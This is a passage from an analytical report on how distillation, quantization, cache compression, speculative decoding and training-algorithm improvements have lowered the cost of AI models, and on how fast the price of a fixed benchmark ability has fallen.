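On MATH, a set of competition problems, a student with a fifth of R1's active parameters scores less than five points below R1, but on the other two tests it scores more than 20 points below. No student equals R1 on any of the three, even with nearly as many active parameters. The students are dense, so their total size is far smaller than R1's, but distillation did not match R1's ability with less arithmetic per token. It did make small models much better than they would have been otherwise. Epoch AI estimates that, without distillation from R1, a Qwen model would have needed several times more computation in initial training to reach the same GPQA score, and orders of magnitude more to reach the same MATH score.

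Epoch AI notes that such a wide gap between two benchmarks is suspicious, since distilled models may do unusually well on the tests people use to measure them. Its other evidence is rough. OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they derive from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recalled knowledge. Epoch AI estimates a several-fold gain across a broad range of tasks, and would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

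### Cheaper tokens at a fixed size

Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. This always saves memory and the time spent fetching data from it, but it speeds up the arithmetic only if the chip has circuits for the shorter format. DeepSeek stores the experts of its V4 models in 4 bits but multiplies them by 8-bit numbers. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), current chips do this no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so for now the whole gain is in memory. Future chips could in theory make the operation a third more efficient.

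Rounding a finished model to 4 bits can damage it, so DeepSeek applies the rounding during the last stages of training so that the weights adapt. DeepSeek has since done the same with most of the KV cache. Each group of 16 cached numbers shares an 8-bit scale, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average instead of 8. The part of the cache that covers the most recent tokens stays at 8 bits because it is more sensitive to rounding.

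Most of the recent savings on long texts come from storing and reading less of the context. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small indexer that scores the relevance of each earlier token, so that for every new token the model reads only the highest-scoring tokens from the cache instead of the whole cache. DeepSeek added this method to an existing model through further training, so developers don't need to train a new model from scratch to use it.

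V4 also merges each group of neighbouring tokens into a single cache entry. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a context of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache, although it has more active parameters. V4.1-Flash also lets several layers share the same entries. These savings multiply because cache size is the size of an entry times the number of entries per layer times the number of layers that keep their own entries.

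*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the resulting cache takes 890 bytes per token of context, a quarter of what the previous Flash model needed and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. At 128,000 tokens, the cache takes 0.11 gigabytes, plus a small fixed-size store for recent tokens, compared with about 42 gigabytes for Llama 3 70B. By Erdil's method, reading this cache once for every output token at a context of 100,000 tokens would cost about $0.015 per million output tokens, compared with $6.06 for Mistral Large 2.

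The same model also needs less computation to read prompts. The upper 20 of its 40 layers build their cache from the output of the 20th layer, so nearly all prompt tokens can skip those upper layers. As a result, it uses 8 billion parameters for reading and 16 billion for writing. Agents benefit most because they read far more than they write.

Speculative decoding attacks the slowness of writing one token at a time. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which needs only one fetch of its weights. It accepts each drafted token with probability

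min(1, p_large ÷ p_draft)

where the two p's are the probabilities that the models give to that token. At the first rejection it discards the rest of the draft and supplies its own token. This rule leaves the output probabilities exactly as they would have been without the draft, so quality doesn't suffer. The time per token is the drafting time plus the checking time, divided by the number of tokens accepted.

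The number of tokens produced per check depends on how predictable the text is. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with its drafting method, a Qwen3 model of 8 billion parameters produced 6.2 tokens per check on school mathematics but only 3.2 on a set of open-ended chat prompts. When the chip is lightly loaded, rejected tokens waste almost no capacity, because its arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Under heavy load, they take up places in the batch that other users' tokens could have had. Longer drafts of fixed length therefore reduced total output, so DeepSeek had been drafting only one token at a time in production.

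DSpark deals with this by adjusting the amount of checking to the load. It estimates how likely each drafted token is to be accepted, ranks all users' tokens together, and sends the most likely ones to be checked as long as doing so raises expected total output. In live traffic on the two V4 models, it produced 51% and 52% more tokens per chip at a moderate speed per user, which lowers the cost per token by about a third. DeepSeek could instead keep total output constant and generate each user's answers 57% to 85% faster. The baseline already drafted one token, so the gain over a system with no drafting would be larger. The paper shows an advantage of up to 661% at very high speeds per user, but Cheng and colleagues don't treat it as representative because the old system could barely run at those speeds.

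Ordinary scheduling also lowers the cost. With continuous batching, a new request replaces a finished one immediately instead of waiting for the whole batch to end. Paged storage divides the cache into small blocks, so the server doesn't have to reserve memory for the longest possible answer. Both allow bigger batches. In Patil's measurements, the cost per token fell 24-fold from light to heavy traffic, which gives an idea of how much full batches save. But software can fill the batch only if enough requests arrive, so part of that saving comes from having more customers.

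Using one of these techniques can reduce the gain from another. DSpark works well because DeepSeek's batches are usually too small to keep the arithmetic units busy, partly because cache space is limited. If a smaller cache makes room for more users, fewer units are idle and less capacity is left to check drafts, so multiplying the published gains together would overstate the total.

### Fewer tokens per task

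Models that reason before answering can write thousands of tokens that the user doesn't need. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same accuracy with about 5 million.

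That is 8.6 times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in cost over eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year. This comparison covers only one pair of models at one score, and the higher token price may reflect a larger model, a larger margin or both. It still shows why the price per token is a poor guide to what a given level of ability costs.

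Developers can train models to be concise. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Models are also getting better at reasoning within a single token's computation, so some problems now need a shorter written chain of reasoning. This may require a bigger model, which would use more active parameters but generate fewer tokens.

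Conversely, DeepSeek says its smaller V4 model matches the larger one on reasoning tasks if it is allowed to reason for longer. The smaller model has 13 billion active parameters and the larger has 49 billion, so the smaller one uses less computation only if it generates less than about 3.8 times as many tokens. To tell whether a small model that matches a large one also costs less to run, readers need to know how many tokens each generates.

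### Do serving improvements run out?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience of training language models, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) that optimisations of this kind always have a limit. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, and a number can't take up less than one bit. He guesses that engineers might make a hasty first version 20 times more efficient, and perhaps 3 times more once the easy fixes are gone, but he doesn't believe they can keep making tenfold gains every two years.

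The figures for real systems support him. DeepSeek's service in early 2025 ran at about 20% utilisation and Patil's fully loaded H100 at about 30%, so perfect software would have made them 3 to 5 times cheaper. Going from 4 bits to 1 would at best give another factor of 4. Reaching both limits would give a total of 13 to 20 times, which progress at 3× a year would use up in less than three years. Neither limit is reachable in practice, and DeepSeek has already found that 4 bits is too few for part of its cache.

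The KV cache shrank 437-fold over a few generations of DeepSeek's models without running into either of Byrnes's limits, because a smaller cache reduces the amount of work rather than making better use of the chip. But this saving is also limited, since the model must still do the arithmetic for its parameters however small the cache is. In V4.1-Flash, going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million adds only a quarter to the arithmetic for each token written. Removing that extra work entirely would save at most 20% of the arithmetic at a million tokens and almost nothing on short texts. Cache memory is no longer much of a constraint either, since a rack of 72 GB300s could hold this model and the main caches of more than 20,000 users with a million tokens each.

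New chips make some further optimisation possible, since engineers have to rewrite software to use them fully. Byrnes warns against counting the resulting savings twice. If a new chip handles 4-bit numbers faster and engineers adapt a model to use them, the saving is already included in the chip's higher speed per dollar and shouldn't be counted again as algorithmic progress. The same applies to the large gains from racks of 72 chips, which need new software but wouldn't exist without the hardware.

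### How much does distillation explain?

If serving improvements run out, something else must have kept the price of a given ability falling. Byrnes hypothesizes, without measuring the effect, that distillation is the main explanation for the estimate of 3× a year. As the biggest models improve, so do the small models that learn from them, and each year a small model passes a score that previously required a large one.

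Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost per parameter had fallen relatively little among high-scoring models, which suggests that most of their progress came from needing fewer parameters. But that analysis used 2025 prices for old and new models alike. Old models served in 2025 run on 2025 software, so the comparison misses most of the improvement in serving.

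Methods other than distillation can also reduce the number of parameters a model needs. The sevenfold saving that Tian and colleagues measured for a mixture of experts alone would account for nearly two years of progress at 3× a year. Byrnes credits the design with a factor of only 2 or 3, though he was estimating savings in training. Longer training and better human-written data also help small models.

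Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), argues that distillation is becoming less important. Developers of open models use it mainly to start teaching a model a new skill, with about a million example answers, before a long process of reinforcement learning. As that process has grown, imitating a teacher has contributed a smaller share of the final performance. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found something similar in the initial stage of training, where a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters gave better results than one with 8 billion. If so, improving a frontier model won't necessarily improve the small models distilled from it.

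Lambert is writing about companies that learn from competitors' models, usually through a paid interface that hides much of the reasoning. Byrnes's account better fits a company that distils its own large model, because the company has full access to it. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that many of the year's leading models were trained with distillation, but that isn't evidence that distillation made them cheaper to serve. For V4, for example, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding and then distilled them into one general model, which combines skills without making the model any smaller.

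On this evidence, distillation is probably one of the larger reasons the price of a given ability has fallen, but nobody has shown that it is the main one. Researchers could settle much of this question by training small models of the same design with and without a teacher model's outputs each year and comparing their scores.

### What can happen again

Distillation is the clearest example of a change that can bring repeated gains, provided that developers keep building better large models and that small models have enough capacity to learn from them. Epoch AI suspects that a model below some number of parameters is too small to be a capable general agent, however good the larger model it learns from. Better data can also bring repeated gains, but producing it costs money each time.

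Mixture of experts is a less clear case. Developers can switch from a dense model only once. They can then make the model sparser, but it needs more memory for the same arithmetic. Tian and colleagues found that the advantage over dense models also grows with the amount of training compute, so an unchanged design would save more in a larger training run. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when extra experts change only the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents. The difference matters because a better constant saves the same percentage at every scale, while a better exponent saves more as models grow. The sparse models that Tian and colleagues trained had at most 28 billion parameters, so it is not known whether the advantage keeps growing in models with a trillion.

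Shorter answers can lower costs further, but only for a while. Reasoning models were new in 2025 and probably wasteful, so some of the drop on FrontierMath may have come from removing that early waste. Harder tasks also include steps that no model can skip, such as running a program and reading the result.

Longer training, shorter number formats, a compressed cache and speculative decoding each save the most when a developer first adopts them. The last three are also the main ways software lowers the cost of running a model of fixed size. An operator who served a 16-bit model in 2025 with an uncompressed cache and no speculative decoding can still save a lot, while DeepSeek, which now uses all four methods, has far less left to gain.

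## How have algorithms and hardware compared in training?

Researchers measured algorithmic progress in training years before they measured it in serving, and many of the rates that forecasters quote come from that older work. The usual measure is training compute, the number of FLOP needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If that number halves in a year, algorithms have improved 2×.

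### Retraining models to a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much training computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses include the right label for 79.1% of the ImageNet test photographs. Hernandez and Brown retrained open-source versions of later networks and counted the FLOP each had used by the time it reached that score. The best network of 2019 needed one forty-fourth as many FLOP as AlexNet, equivalent to a halving every 16 months, or a 1.7× efficiency gain per year. If hardware performance had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law, it would have gained 11× over the same period.

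The 44× figure depends on small choices, such as how much of AlexNet's training to count. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and counting only those passes would have reduced the gain to 30×. The figure also excludes the advances that first made AlexNet's score possible, so Hernandez and Brown thought the true gain was probably larger. In translation, where they had fewer data points, they found a 61-fold reduction in training compute over three years.

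*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) showed how much the measured rate of progress depends on the target accuracy. Old networks can reach a low target with a moderate amount of extra compute, but might need an impractically large amount to reach a high one. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every three weeks.

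### Fitting one curve to many models

Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted a single equation to the published results of many image-recognition models. In their equation, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, and effective compute is

log(effective compute) = constant + p × years since 2012 + q × log(training compute)

Here q is the benefit of more compute and p is the benefit of a later publication date. Dividing p by q converts a year of better methods into the extra compute that would have helped as much. The required compute halved every 9 months by this estimate (95% interval 4 to 25 months), which is a 2.5-fold reduction each year.

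They also estimated how much of the improvement in accuracy came from each source. The answer depends on the order in which the sources are added. Suppose an old model scores 60%, new algorithms alone would raise it to 75%, more compute alone to 72%, and both together to 80%. Algorithms add 15 points if they come first and 8 if they come second. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each source's contribution over all possible orders, so algorithms get 11.5 of the 20 points and compute gets 8.5.

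Between AlexNet and ViT-H/14, a much larger later model, this method attributed 44% of the improvement to compute, 44% to algorithms and 12% to data. For other pairs of models, the algorithms' share ranged from 25% to 71%, with the higher shares mostly in the early years.

When training progress is split between algorithms and compute, the compute share includes buying more chips as well as improving them. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law would account for only an 8-fold increase over those six years. Nearly all the rest came from developers buying more chips and running them in parallel, which improves a model but doesn't make a given result cheaper.

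Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They held fixed the error in predicting text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. Their equation is the Chinchilla law from the previous section, usually without its constant E, but with each parameter and each token of training text worth more every year:

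L = A ÷ (N × g^t)^a + B ÷ (D × h^t)^b

where t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly gains in the value of a parameter and of a token. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the combined gain is g × h. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a fixed error halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is 2.7× a year.

At that pace, algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, while the compute used in actual training runs grew about a million-fold. In the Shapley split, scaling up accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The halving time is close to the one for images, so the smaller share for algorithms probably reflects faster growth in training compute.

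The equation assumes that methods improve steadily over time and are equally good for all developers at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose how much compute to use partly according to how good their methods are. If the data don't show which developers have better methods, the fit will attribute some of the methods' effect to compute, or some of compute's effect to methods. Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 study, accepts the objection in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calling it potentially devastating and saying that progress might be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated. A recalculation with updated data has also widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

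### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

If algorithms became thousands of times more efficient, researchers should be able to find the improvements responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them with ablation experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. (Gundlach also led *The Price of Progress*, the study of serving prices.) An ablation changes one component of a model, such as the optimiser that adjusts its weights, and measures how this changes the compute needed to reach the same error.

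Most of the tested changes improved efficiency by less than 2×. The separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9× as efficient as the baseline because some of their effects overlap. Including published estimates for mixtures of experts (2×), better data (3×) and better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6×) brings the total to 76×. The 22,000× figure is still about 290 times as large.

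Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. The larger was the replacement of the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, by the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They trained both at a range of small sizes and fitted a power law to each:

error above the minimum = constant × compute^(−s)

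The exponent s was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extrapolation, switching from an LSTM to a transformer reduces the compute needed for a typical notable model of 2023 by a factor of 352.

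The other scale-dependent change was the switch to the Chinchilla scaling law. Developers had been following an earlier law, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, that recommended models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Correcting this saves little compute in small training runs but reduces the compute needed by 3.7× at 2023 scale. Changes that help equally at every size contribute a further 2.6×, bringing the total reduction to about 3,360×. Measured in logarithms, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that total.

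A fitted yearly rate can show algorithmic progress even when no one has developed a new algorithm. With training compute growing 4.1× a year, an unchanged mixture-of-experts transformer design gains 63% a year relative to LSTMs because developers train it in larger runs. The same design has a constant 2× advantage over a dense transformer, so it shows no progress relative to that baseline.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the problem. Economists usually assume that ability equals A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. In the extreme version, ability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, after which ability stays at T² until training compute increases.

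The 3,360× figure is far from certain. It relies on extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10^17, more than five orders of magnitude lower. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. It is more certain that the transformer's advantage grows with scale than how large it becomes, because the advantage already grew within the tested range. Ho and colleagues had warned that their data did not show a saving as large as 22,000×, and that modern methods might not make very small models as good as large old ones.

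### How much is better data?

The fitted equations can't separate the effect of better model designs from that of cleaner training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that better data account for most of the progress, because developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text, while model designs changed little between 2022 and 2024.

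In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. They measured the compute needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Compared with 2019, newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The newest text and design together reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, well below the 44 expected if the separate gains multiplied.

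The rate is also well below the 2.7× of Ho and colleagues, partly because the largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, too few to show gains that appear only at scale. Data quality probably also matters more for small models, since they have little capacity to spare for bad text. The experiment therefore supports Millidge for small models but does not settle the balance in frontier models.

### Catching up with an existing model

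All these estimates leave out most of post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. Analyses that include more of it find much faster algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, where a model's expected score depends on its ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The scale allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI gives the paper's main estimate as 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×.

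A simpler method is to pick a score, find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and draw a line through those models. Scher (2025), whose estimate is also on Epoch AI's list, did this for models from 2023 to 2025. The training compute needed fell by a median of 16× a year across score levels, and by almost 60× a year in an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data.

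This is the speed of matching an ability someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. Followers know that the goal is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the original training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. That exclusion is fair for a company that can use the teacher anyway, but the figure is little evidence of how fast the frontier would advance on a fixed budget.

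The lines also rest on very few models, often between two and eight. At one score level, the method gives a fall of 30,000× a year. In another case, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the training compute about a month after Grok 4's release. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of 244 million over a year, but the example shows only that Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its score. Developers may also tune newer models to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

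Scher's overall guess was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Ho and Denain's team used a similar direct method and got a central estimate of 10×, with results from 2× to 400×. Anson Ho's personal best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10× a year (80% interval 2× to 50×). A rate of several times a year seems well supported for catching up, but the 60× estimate depends too much on how the lines are weighted to be used in a forecast.

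### Algorithms against hardware

The table combines each algorithmic rate with the two hardware rates from earlier in the report, 1.3× and 1.49× a year in computing per dollar. The last two columns give the share of the fall in cost, for training to a fixed result, that would come from algorithms. The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the rates.

| Source | Fixed result | Compute saved per year | Algorithms' share, hardware at 1.3× | Algorithms' share, hardware at 1.49× |
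|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's score | 1.7× | 66% | 57% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on images | 2.5× | 78% | 70% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Error in predicting text | 2.7× | 79% | 71% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 scale | Error in predicting text | 2.1× | 74% | 65% |
| Patel and Han, small models | Score on easy benchmarks | 1.57× | 63% | 53% |
| Anson Ho, personal best guess | General ability | 10× | 90% | 85% |

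Algorithms improved more than hardware in every row, though sometimes only slightly, except for small training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a decade of algorithmic progress at perhaps 20×, compared with 32× for Moore's law.

A comparison in dollars gives a similar result. Training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, cost about $43,000. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes reports that a small open project called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, roughly 600 times less than GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. Byrnes guesses that 6× of this came from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from running them more efficiently. By these guesses, hardware accounts for 28% of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

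### Why the rates don't carry over to serving

Training compute rises with both the number of parameters (N) and the amount of text (D), but the arithmetic per served token rises only with N. Better text that halves the D needed therefore halves training compute but leaves the arithmetic per served token unchanged, unless the developer uses the saved compute to train a smaller model for longer. If the yearly gain of 2.7× came equally from reducing N and D, the arithmetic per served token would fall by a factor of √2.7, or about 1.6, each year. If the gain came entirely from reducing D, the arithmetic per served token would not change.

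Ho and colleagues estimated that 17% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3 came from more efficient use of data and only 2% from more efficient use of parameters. But Ho has since described this split as weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse it.

EfficientNet-b0, the network behind the 44-fold saving in training, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training data than AlexNet and half as much arithmetic per image. Only the second saving carries over to inference, so running it would still take half the arithmetic of running AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown found the largest saving in inference in another network, ShuffleNet, which matched AlexNet with 18 times less computing per image after five years. For the harder score set by ResNet-50, inference became 10 times more efficient in three and a half years. Those rates, 1.8× and 1.9× a year,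 are close to the 1.7× for training, and Hernandez and Brown suggested that training and inference might improve at similar speeds. However, they had only two comparisons for inference, both in image recognition.

Some of the most useful changes for serving don't show up in training studies. Patel and Han point out that grouped-query attention, a design that shrinks the KV cache, doesn't count as progress in their measurements. They also note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, partly to make them cheaper to run. Judged by training compute alone, this extra training counts as waste.

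Reasoning models can need less training compute but cost more to run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that learning to reason is worth as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute, but the model then writes far more tokens per answer. In one of Scher's comparisons, Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with about a tenth of the compute of a 72-billion-parameter model released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. But it cost more to use, because its answers were much longer and its price per token was similar.

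The rate of 2.7× for training is close to the 3× that *The Price of Progress* found for serving, but Byrnes argues that the resemblance is a coincidence. He attributes the training figure mostly to the growing advantage of transformers in larger runs, and the serving figure mostly to distillation.

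## How fast has the price of a given ability fallen?

Prices measure progress in running models more directly than training studies do. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13× a year since 2023. Other published rates range from less than 2× to 900× a year, largely because they measure different things.

Estimates of how fast the price has fallen all combine the effects of cheaper chips, better models and software, and changes in sellers' margins. A company can lower its price without any technical progress by selling at a loss to win customers.

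### The method, step by step

The usual method resembles Scher's for training compute. Researchers choose a benchmark score and, for each date, find the cheapest model on sale that reaches it. They then fit a straight line to the logarithms of the record-low prices over time. If the base-10 logarithm falls by b a year, the price falls by a factor of 10^b a year.

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). The table gives their records for a score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. GPT-4 reached that score in March 2023.

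| Date | Record-setting model | Price per million tokens | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year. The first and last prices alone give a 27-fold annual fall, because the line starts at $53, above the actual price, and ends at $0.08, below it. The actual price fell unevenly, dropping nearly 290-fold in 14 months and then hardly changing for seven.

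*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, popularized the approach. Appenzeller used MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only model that could score 42 on it, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small Llama model could match that score for $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold fall, or 10× a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first model to reach, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months.

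People still use that 10× figure as a rule of thumb, but it is based on a single benchmark and on models from only three developers. It is also out of date, because it predates the wide use of reasoning models, whose long answers make the price per token a poor guide to the cost of a task.

### Thirteen times a year

Roodman's estimate is for the cost per question on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes the method as taking the cheapest route to each score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. A new model can therefore set a record if it has a lower price per token or needs fewer tokens.

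The cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original cost after four quarters (0.53^4), a 13× fall per year. It fell faster for mathematics, at 50% to 52% a quarter (16× to 19× a year), and more slowly for games, at 39% to 43% (7× to 10×). *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the report and adds that coarser evidence suggests a similar pace back to late 2021.

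They also calculate that this is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing. The six must be a ratio of logarithms, because simply dividing 13 by 54, their figure for electricity, would imply that electricity had become more expensive. Computing would then have become about 1.5× cheaper each year (13^(1/6)), close to the 1.49× that Epoch AI finds for recent AI chips.

Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. Reaching that score cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. Tabarrok (2026) repeats the example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* to illustrate the 13-fold average, but the price in this example fell much faster than that, by about 80-fold a year.

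Roodman and Bye call the earlier model in the comparison o3 and date its release to 31 January 2025. They probably mean o3-mini, which OpenAI released that day, because the full o3 didn't come out until April.

At the other end, they seem to use a reduced price. Luna came out on 9 July 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. Willison (2026) recorded a cut to $0.20 and $1.20 on 30 July, one day short of 18 months after o3-mini's release. The cost per question, $0.0004, also suggests they used the reduced price. At the launch price, it would pay for at most 67 output tokens, even if input were free, and few models could work through a hard science problem in so few. At the reduced price, it would pay for up to 333.

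If so, the 725-fold fall includes a fivefold price cut made three weeks after launch. At Luna's launch price, the fall would have been 145-fold, or about 32× a year. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* puts Luna's cost per task at roughly 6% of what comparable models cost a year earlier, a smaller fall of about 17×.

### New abilities get cheaper fastest

The 13× is an average over scores that models had only just reached and scores they had reached long before. When models first reach a score, the cost of reaching it falls 66% a quarter, or 75× a year. Two years later, it falls only 32% a quarter, or 4.7× a year. If the decline slows steadily in between, the cost falls about 350-fold over the first two years, twice as much as at a constant 13× a year. Over the first 18 months it falls about 140-fold, close to the fall in the GPQA example at Luna's launch price.

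Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) records a clear example. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first full reasoning model. DeepSeek then released R1 at $0.55, 96% less. Du argues that the premium must have come from market power, because no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. This argument assumes that DeepSeek's price covered its costs, and the company's own figures for early 2025 support that assumption.

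The method also makes the early fall look steep. The record for a score starts with the first model to reach it, which is often a flagship built to be as capable as possible regardless of cost, so the starting price tends to be high. If the same company releases a smaller, cheaper model with the same score a month later, the annualized price decline is enormous, even though the company may have developed the two models together.

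The price of matching an old score can't fall below that of the cheapest model on sale. By October 2024, the cheapest model in Cottier and colleagues' data that matched GPT-3's 44% on MMLU was a Gemini model that scored 75% and cost $0.07 per million tokens. Buyers who needed only GPT-3's ability had to buy a much better model because nobody in the data sold a worse one for less. From then on, the price of GPT-3's ability could fall only as fast as the price of the smallest models on sale.

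A study's result therefore depends on how old its scores are. Cottier and colleagues found that the steepest price falls were the most recent, and doubted that they would last. Those falls were also for the newest and highest scores, so they don't show that progress in general was speeding up.

### Other measurements

Cottier and colleagues found that the price per token fell by 9× to 900× a year across their six benchmarks, depending on the score. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol et al., 2025) measures the expected cost of one correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. A model that costs one cent per attempt and succeeds one time in five has a cost-of-pass of five cents. That makes it cheaper per correct answer than a model that always succeeds but costs six cents per attempt, as long as the user can recognise a correct answer. On this measure, the cost fell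 24.5× a year on MATH-500 but only 3.23× on the harder AIME 2024.

The cost of coding fell faster than the cost of either kind of mathematics. On WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, which is a fall of about 64× a year.

Several estimates of the price drop use the Intelligence Index, a score that Artificial Analysis calculates from many tests. MIRI finds that the cost of running these evaluations fell by a factor of about 73 a year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, finds that a given level on the index costs a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. The post came out three weeks after the Luna price cut, which may have made the estimated drop larger.

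Zhu, an economist at Oxford, gets a far lower rate with a hedonic index, a standard statistical method for products whose quality keeps improving. The method fits the prices of all models on sale to their estimated ability, and measures how the price at a fixed ability changes from month to month. Zhu estimated ability from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at fixed ability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7× (95% interval 1.1× to 2.4×).

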